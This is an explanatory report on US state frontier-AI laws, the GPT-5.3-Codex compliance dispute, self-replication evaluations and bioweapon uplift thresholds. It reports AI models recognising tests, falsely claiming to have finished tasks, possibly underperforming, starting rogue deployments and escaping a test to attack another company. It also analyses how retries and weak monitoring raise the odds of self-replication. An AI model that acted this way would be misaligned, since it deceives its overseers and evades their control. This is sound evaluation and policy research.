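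A large developer can be liable for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a "materially false or misleading statement", or failing to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue limit, that maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be at least €15 million. The statute does not specify whether a month-long breach counts as one violation or thirty.

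Suppose Tarn is large enough for these laws to apply. If it ran its test only 20 times instead of the promised 50, or sold the model without restrictions after it scored above the 10% threshold, the Attorney General could prove a violation from Tarn's own records.

The Attorney General could do very little if Tarn had set the threshold at 50%. The law requires a company to describe how it defines its thresholds but does not require them to be reasonable. Tarn may also change its thresholds. If the change is material, Tarn must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the justification. The statute does not specify whether the old version still binds Tarn until the new one is published.

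The ban on misleading statements lets the state indirectly question a poor test. If Tarn announced that its model could not help anyone attack a water company, its three successful runs would make the statement false. If Tarn had recorded no successes because its staff tested for only one afternoon, the same statement might still be misleading. Tarn could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. It could also avoid most of the legal risk by making a narrower claim, such as that the model "did not reach our threshold".

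Nobody outside the company has to check any of this routinely. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. There were more than four years left to train auditors, so a shortage of qualified ones would have been a poor reason to drop the clause.

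SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing these risks for telling the Attorney General about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The law gives no agency a new power to test models itself, whereas the EU's AI Office has that power.

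### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had left out safeguards its own framework required.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes how the company tested cyber ability with hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks that the model had to attack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds set for all three tests. OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. The company noted that the results did not prove High ability, because the simulated networks lacked the defenders and clutter of real ones. Because it could not rule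 out High ability, it treated the model as High.

The disputed words are in a table in the Preparedness Framework. For High cyber ability, one safeguard entry begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. *Misalignment* here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

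The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass OpenAI's restrictions could undermine the company's control of every other risk. *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project argued that High cyber ability alone triggered the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In a note in the system card, the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify what it meant. It told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan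 Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project's reading fits the safeguards column better, because a reader would look there for a condition on a safeguard. But the ambiguity predates OpenAI's defence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, read the table much as the Midas Project later did, but qualified its reading with "probably".

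Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also contains some evidence against OpenAI's view. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. This evidence is inconclusive, because working for a long time on a task set by experts is different from running an attack alone.

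OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The framework does not specify how to treat such uncertainty, and in this case OpenAI's choice determined whether the safeguards applied.

If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it had the required safeguards. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. OpenAI might still argue that the requirement never applied, because it had treated the model as High only as a precaution.

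The ambiguity would not automatically excuse the company. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not breaches of a framework. Courts must also interpret the Act liberally in favour of its purposes. A court would still have to decide what the framework required before it could find a breach.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public outcome is known as of early December 2026. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder suggested that newer OpenAI models had reached the framework's Critical level, according to Fortune (2026).

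The dispute shows how much an outsider can check under this kind of law. The Midas Project made a precise accusation from two published documents, without access to the model or OpenAI's internal records. But a ruling would establish only whether OpenAI had kept its promise, and neither the Attorney General nor OpenAI would have to show whether the model was dangerous.

### New York and Illinois

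New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions and duties, including the figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million and the two definitions above. It requires slightly more of the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. This wording gives the state some basis for rejecting an empty framework, but not for rejecting a bad threshold.

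New York assigns supervision to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must give the office a statement of their ownership and contacts, and they share its operating costs. The office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists whistleblower protection among the provisions in SB 53 but not in RAISE.

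Illinois also used the same definitions, but it restored the annual audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than California had proposed.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
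| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois starts when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company can't wait until it is certain. But both states kept California's narrow definition of an incident, so they will receive reports of the same few events, but sooner. All three states leave enforcement in court to their Attorneys General. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois penalties and start dates.

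The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience working with technical experts in AI safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies.

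The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The frameworks section also bans misleading statements, so the auditor must consider both whether Tarn ran all 50 tests and whether it described its results honestly. Incident reporting is in a different section and falls outside the audit.

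The auditor does not have to judge whether Tarn's practice network or its 10% threshold is any good. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this is a compliance review. The Act also does not expressly entitle the auditor to run the model. An auditor could argue that running it is "reasonably necessary" to check a published score, and the first audits will probably show how companies respond to that argument.

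Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency also get a redacted copy, and their right to request access does not cover the redacted passages. An official who suspected that Tarn had redacted an unfavorable finding would therefore have to get the full report some other way, such as through an investigation. Tarn must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward.

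Tarn chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. The Act requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not require companies to change auditors or the state to appoint them.

### "Trust but verify"

The best argument for these laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write better ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions while requiring them to disclose the evidence. Legislators can then use that evidence to write stricter rules. Several contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to organisations with a stake in the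 law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute partly supports this view. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it interpreted its own framework, and other companies and legislators learned that it matters which column of a framework contains the phrase "in conjunction with". OpenAI published safety reports before SB 53, but the law now prevents large developers from stopping.

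The laws will produce less evidence than their supporters hope. Companies publish summaries and can redact them to protect trade secrets or security. Because the definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, the states will also learn little about near misses, which would be the most useful evidence for preventing an unprecedented disaster.

The main argument against the approach is that it rewards vague promises. The Midas Project accused OpenAI because OpenAI's table contained the word "require". If the entry had begun with "consider", the Midas Project would have had no case, even though OpenAI's conduct and the risk would have been the same. Companies can therefore protect themselves by choosing weaker wording the next time they revise their frameworks. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI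 risk mitigation*, argue that the framework already contained no definite commitments. The disputed table partly supports this, since its safeguards appear under the heading "guidelines".

Publication limits this problem somewhat. If Tarn replaced "we will restrict sales" with "we may consider restricting sales", it would have to publish and justify the change, and journalists, customers and insurers could judge it for themselves. But that depends on somebody noticing and caring, and an Illinois auditor would check only whether Tarn had kept the weaker promise.

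Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without audits, California has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to discover violations. A watchdog group did make the GPT-5.3-Codex accusation by reading public documents. Such a group would probably have missed a company that published a clear framework and quietly ignored it. Illinois's audits are a serious answer to this criticism, but they do not help with vague promises. To fix those, a state would have to require specific commitments or let someone reject a threshold that is too high.

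### Federal law

As of early December 2026, Congress has not replaced these state laws with a federal one. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the order does not repeal any state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation. Dougherty (2026) reported legislators' estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the American AI market. In 2026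 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three states' laws into federal law and then bar states from regulating in this area, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Such a law would require annual audits nationwide if it followed Illinois, but would cancel them before they start if it followed California. In either case, a state that later wanted to judge the thresholds themselves would need permission from Congress.

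## Self-replication and loss of control

The EU's code requires companies to consider loss of human control over a model, and the American laws cover models that evade their developers' control. Researchers have mostly tested one version of this danger, self-replication, in which a model copies itself to computers its developer does not control, obtains money and computing power, and persists when people try to remove it. The developer could then no longer stop the model by switching off its own servers, because someone would have to find and disable every copy.

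### The first tests

METR, then called ARC Evals, published an early set of tests for self-replication in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model has it if, without help, it can make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new systems, and change its approach when one fails. The definition deliberately does not require the model to steal its own weights from its developer, so that the threshold is still useful if someone else leaks them.

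The researchers built four agents by connecting GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to software tools, and gave each agent 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to download a small language model and train it to handle longer texts. A person marked each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. When a model refused, the researchers replaced its refusal with a statement of agreement and let it continue, because they were measuring ability, not willingness.

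The agents finished only the easiest tasks. In a phishing exercise, one took more than a hundred actions but researched a stranger with the same name as its target.

Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they believed were easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that failed the tasks would very probably also fail to replicate. This is a sound design for a test meant to rule out an ability, and it supported their conclusion that the four agents they tested were far from able to replicate. However, they wrote that the tests were "not adequate to rule out" the ability in near-future agents, and expected that further training of the existing models could produce much more competent agents.

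### The Fudan "red line" claim

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two freely downloadable models could replicate themselves, which many international statements had called a red line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024), the team told each model to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and did not intervene. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B produced a separate working copy in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B did so in five. OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own models, which ranked higher on public leaderboards, could not replicate.

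Ten trials were enough to show that both models could do the task, but there is a dispute about what it tested. Each model started in a folder containing its own files, on a machine powerful enough to run two copies, and nobody tried to stop it. It did not have to obtain its weights, earn money, get into someone else's computer or survive an attempt to remove it. The experiment therefore mainly tested one ability on METR's list, installation.

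The team's claim about avoiding shutdown has a similar limit. The researchers added code that instructed the system to copy itself whenever it received a shutdown signal, so it was following an instruction when it copied itself.

The Fudan team defended its design in a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), which reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate. The team argued that companies had tested separate subtasks, whereas it had tested the whole process. This criticism is fair, because a model may manage every subtask and still fail to combine them. But the process the team tested was much shorter than the one that worried METR.

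A law that banned self-replicating models would have covered Qwen2.5-72B under the Fudan definition but probably not under METR's. To be enforceable, the law would have to specify the starting conditions, including whether the model already has its own files and access to a second computer, and whether anyone is defending that computer.

### RepliBench

In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a much larger set of tests. *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four abilities, which it tests with 20 families of tasks: obtaining the model's own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. (The institute's announcement gives the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.) In one family, the model had to open an account with a simulated cloud provider. In another, it had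 to pass the kind of identity check banks use.

The institute tested seven models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute used only the hardest versions. The score, called *pass@10*, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it can be much higher than the model's success rate on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds at a task 6.7% of the time scores about 50%, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 is about 0.5.

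Every model failed the identity check. The models also had trouble getting past realistic protections on their weights and setting up copies that kept running. The institute concluded that none of them could yet perform every component of self-replication, and explained how a developer could use such a result in a safety argument: "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It did not claim that a model that could perform them all would succeed at replicating in the real world.

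The argument works only if each task is necessary, and passing the identity check is not. Renting computers in the ordinary way requires it, but a model can avoid it by breaking into a computer instead.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 families. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60%. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

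### From separate steps to the whole chain

Suppose Tarn divides self-replication into five steps and tests its model on each separately. The model succeeds in 80% of attempts at each of the first four steps, but in only 5% of attempts at the last, staying on the new computer. Its average score of 65% could mislead a reader into thinking that the model would replicate more often than not.

Suppose a model scores 80% on four steps of a five-step chain and 5% on the other. If it gets one attempt at each step and the results are independent, its chance of completing the chain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 2%. The weak step is the main reason this is so low, but even a model that scored 80% on all five steps would complete the chain only about 33% of the time.

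Success at one step may not be independent of success at the others, however. If the model fails mainly because it loses track of long tasks, the runs that fail at one step will often fail at the others too. With five steps at 80% each, the chance of completing the chain could then be as high as 80%, compared with 33% if the steps were independent. It could also be far below 33% if small mistakes at one step make the next one harder. Separate tests can't distinguish these cases, because each one starts from a clean set-up.

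Retries matter even more. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt leads someone to notice the model and shut it down. If the model keeps trying until it succeeds or is shut down, its chance of getting through the step is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

Multiplying the results for Tarn's five steps, with one at 5% and the others at 80%, gives these figures:

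| Chance that a failed attempt gets the model shut down | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |

The model's test scores are the same in every row. High scores on most steps therefore indicate a high chance of completing the chain when the model has plenty of time and failures do little to set it back, even if one step is very hard. They are much weaker evidence of this when somebody is watching. The calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, which overestimates the model's chances if it repeats the same mistake and underestimates them if it learns from its failures.

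### Whole-chain tests in 2026

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a longer chain of steps than the Fudan team's. In these tests, run at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, a model had to break into a practice server, copy a language model onto it and get the copy to answer requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs. Stronger models have since replaced all of these.

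The open model Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of runs but completed the whole self-replication chain in only 19%. It found the files it had to copy in about 40% of the runs where it gained control, and about three-quarters of the runs where it found them ended with a working copy.

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures. A company could truthfully report either figure. The higher figure is the right one for a capability threshold because the AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

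Air and colleagues made the break-in easy by giving each server a single simple flaw and no defences. Claude and GPT could not reach their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look far less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring. His objection places the experiment in the bottom row of the table above and real companies further up.

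The experiment did show that a copy can go on to copy itself. Given a single instruction on a computer in Canada, a smaller Qwen model spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, and each copy broke into the next server without human help. In more controlled runs, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded less often further along the chain, producing a working copy in 9% of attempts at the second server and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to make another, so the number of copies grows only if each keeps running long enough to make that many attempts.

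Survival is easier when there are many copies. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) gives evidence of this from an experiment in an isolated network. It reports that individual break-in attempts were fragile, but that the copies could keep returning to difficult targets until an attempt succeeded.

In October, Anthropic's researchers extended the threat model to cheap household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that small models could do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed all the steps in sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. They also estimated that a self-replicating model of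 this kind might take days to double its number of copies, which would give defenders some time to react.

Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that the testers had removed some security steps. Because those steps were missing, Zhou and Freeman treated the result as an upper bound and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

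In nearly all of these experiments, someone told the model to replicate, so the results show whether it can replicate, not whether it would without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring the latter. An agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down, and the testers watch whether the agent copies itself. Both kinds of test matter to a regulator, because a criminal can tell a model to replicate, and a developer that fears losing control of its own model needs to know what the model does without that instruction.

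### From company threshold to legal category

Self-replication was one of the first dangers for which a company set a numerical threshold. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter security and misuse protections, if a model showed early signs of the ability. Anthropic defined early signs as an aggregate success rate of 50% on a list of tasks.

An outsider could check that number, but it was a poor measure of the danger. Tarn's model would exceed the threshold with an average of 65%, although it has only a 2% chance of completing the chain in a single attempt. Another model might score 85% on two steps and zero on the other three, for an average of 34%. If it had found a route that needed only those two steps, it would complete the chain 72% of the time and still be below the threshold.

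Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI have both since demoted self-replication. In 2024 Anthropic made it a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require ASL-3 safeguards, and in 2026 dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework moved it from a "tracked" category to a "research" category, so a bad result no longer delays a release.

A company might reasonably set its thresholds on the dangerous things a model could do after copying itself, since the copy does little harm otherwise. But the companies demoted self-replication while models were rapidly getting better at it, and California's Attorney General can't enforce a threshold that a company has deleted.

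The EU's code still covers self-replication, but as part of a larger category, loss of control. Samwald and colleagues define this category as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...", and name self-replication as one possible source among several, including deception, self-improvement and power-seeking. Signatories choose which abilities their loss-of-control tiers measure, so a company could comply without testing for self-replication if it could justify the omission.

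The larger category, loss of control, includes dangers that a replication test would miss. In 2026 METR studied how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use unreleased models internally. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, METR concluded that models could now start small "rogue deployments", in which they pursue their own goals without permission. Such a model might never leave the company's computers. A model that escapes from a test and attacks another company, as two of OpenAI's did in July 2026, is also out of control, whether or not it copies itself.

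The same breadth makes the category hard to test. Every model sometimes ignores an instruction, and the code does not specify how often this can happen before people can no longer "reliably" direct it. Deception and power-seeking depend on how a model tends to behave in situations testers may not have thought of. By contrast, an auditor can check whether a model put a working copy of itself on a protected computer, and two auditors watching the same run would probably agree.

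The category's boundary is also unclear. If a criminal deliberately released a self-replicating model that nobody could then shut down, the EU's definition would seem to apply, even though the model did what the criminal wanted. A company might instead classify this scenario as cyber offence. Because the company has to consider both risks, the classification matters less than whether it tests the model's ability to self-replicate.

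Europe has the better legal duty, because a company can lose control of a model in many ways and a law that covered only copying would soon look arbitrary. But the AI Office needs some evidence that it can compare across companies. It could ask every signatory for a whole-chain replication test with stated starting conditions, and treat the result as one part of the assessment. A company whose model failed to replicate itself would still have to address the other routes to loss of control.

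### What a pass is worth

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. This makes a pass weaker legal evidence, because a model that does not replicate itself in a test it has recognised may still do so elsewhere.

The AI Security Institute ran into this problem with RepliBench. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to complete the task. Others skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or claimed to have finished without doing anything. If a tester counts these runs as failures, the model looks less capable than it is. The institute had not caught any model deliberately underperforming during its test runs, so there is no reason to assume that every model that fails the task is hiding its ability. But it found that its methods for detecting underperformance became less accurate on more complex tasks, and self-replication is a long and complex task.

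A regulator can reduce the problem by asking why each run failed. Suppose Tarn reported 50 attempts with no replications, and the transcripts showed that the model had refused or remarked on the simulation in 20 of them. Only the other 30 could be evidence of the model's ability, and any in which the model had recognised the test without mentioning it would not count either.

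## Bioweapon uplift

With biological weapons, developers have worried more about what a person could do with a model's help than about what a model can do by itself, which is what the self-replication tests measure. *Uplift* is how much better a person performs with a model than without it. To measure it, testers need volunteers, a comparison group that works without the model, and a task that resembles making a weapon without being dangerous.

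### The wording of the thresholds

Anterola and colleagues collected the biological thresholds of three leading developers. The table gives the main phrases of each company's lower threshold, followed by the definition that Samwald and colleagues wrote for the same risk in the EU's code. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | Who gets help | How much help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
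| Anthropic, "CB-1" (2026) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help" | They "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI, "High" (2025) | "'novice' actors" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021 | They "create known biological or chemical threats" |
| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" (2025) | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
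| EU code (2025) | "malicious actors" | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or "significantly increasing the potential impact" | CBRN "attacks or accidents" |

The three company thresholds mean roughly the same thing, but an auditor would have to settle several questions before applying any of them.

None of the phrases contains a number. "Significantly" could refer to a ratio or a difference, and the two can rank models differently. A model that raised an amateur's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% would multiply it by ten but add less than one success per hundred attempts. A model that raised it from 50% to 60% would multiply it by only 1.2 but add ten successes per hundred attempts. The EU's definition uses "significantly" twice without specifying which meaning applies.

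"Novice" and "basic technical backgrounds" are just as loose. In 2025 Anthropic gave an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) as an example of a basic technical background. That covers both a physicist who has never held a pipette and a biologist who spent every summer in a laboratory. The biologist needs less help, so a company could get quite different results depending on which it recruited.

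The baseline for measuring uplift is also uncertain. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's phrase includes no baseline. Testers usually compare people who have AI with people who have today's internet and no AI. If the internet has become more useful since 2021, such a test understates uplift as OpenAI defines it.

Finally, the thresholds cover different outcomes. OpenAI's covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, so an auditor would need to estimate how many people would attempt an attack. The EU's definition includes accidents and is not limited to novices, so a model that gives novices no help could still pose a risk under the code.

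Anthropic has cast doubt on the wording of its own thresholds. It wrote in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1, as Anterola and colleagues report. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns significant help to stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams, in causing far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" give significant help if the wording is taken "at face value", but it called this "a very literal reading" and expected to revise the text. If California's Attorney General sued over the framework, a court would probably start with the literal reading, even if Anthropic is right that the wording describes the danger poorly.

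### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose precaution

Anthropic's 2025 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model able to "significantly assist" people with basic STEM backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under those safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. Opus 4 clearly outperformed the previous model on some tasks related to weapons, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not finished its evaluation and said it might return to weaker protections if they proved sufficient. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME, "We at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

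The safeguards included *classifiers*, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also strengthened its protection of the model's weights and paid outsiders to find *jailbreaks*, ways of phrasing requests that get around a model's restrictions.

Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial described in Anthropic's Claude 4 system card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave an uplift of 1.7 times. Every plan still contained critical failures.

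Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was therefore within the acceptable range. Anthropic still judged it "sufficiently close" to the threshold that the company was "unable to rule out" that the model had crossed it.

This was a sensible reading of a small trial. Both averages have a margin of ±13 points. If that margin describes the spread among participants and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift is 1.7 to 3.7 times. The trial therefore could not show whether the uplift was above or below 2.8 times.

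The upper line had a worse problem, because no model could have reached the fivefold uplift it required. Even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, their average score would have been only four times the internet group's 25%. Anthropic set an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a difference of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 75. An auditor could find this error with simple arithmetic, but only because Anthropic published both the scores and the lines.

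Other tests gave conflicting results. On one of two long virology exercises, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as evidence for ASL-3. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic had to weigh these results together, so an auditor could check each score but could not derive Anthropic's decision from the scores.

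At least one developer, Anthropic, had run a trial with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic in July of that year and none for the six other developers it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI took a similar precaution that month when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate other software, and treated it as High in biology. It did the same with GPT-5 in August, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues. In November, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below its own threshold. Since the companies use different wording and tests, these assessments do not show that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous than GPT-5.

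In 2026 the precautionary classification became routine at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in April. In June Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged it below CB-2, and it later reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still gave a less powerful model, Claude Sonnet 5, a milder assessment, calling its uplift "limited", though it was uncertain about this.

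### What question tests measure

Question tests are the least expensive way to gather evidence. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT) to measure the practical knowledge virologists use when an experiment goes wrong. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. In the hardest version, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Experts answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%.

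Anthropic used that expert average as its threshold. By May 2025 it considered the test saturated because even its previous model had outperformed the experts. Anterola and colleagues consider it unsaturated because GPT-5.5 scored only about 52% in April 2026, which left later models room to improve. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the test can still rank models but an expert-level threshold no longer separates the leading ones.

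Ranking models is also becoming difficult. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives results for a related test on human pathogens. A score of 31% beats the median expert, and the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other.

The report also shows how easily an auditor could compare the wrong numbers. Beam used only the VCT's text questions, leaving out the 172 of 279 that require images. A company could truthfully report a "VCT score" from the full test or from the text questions alone.

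An auditor with access to the questions and the model can repeat such a test in an afternoon. A high score shows that the model can provide useful information, but a novice may be unable to ask for it, recognise a wrong answer or carry out the instructions. Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether novices do better with AI.

### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the larger study in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

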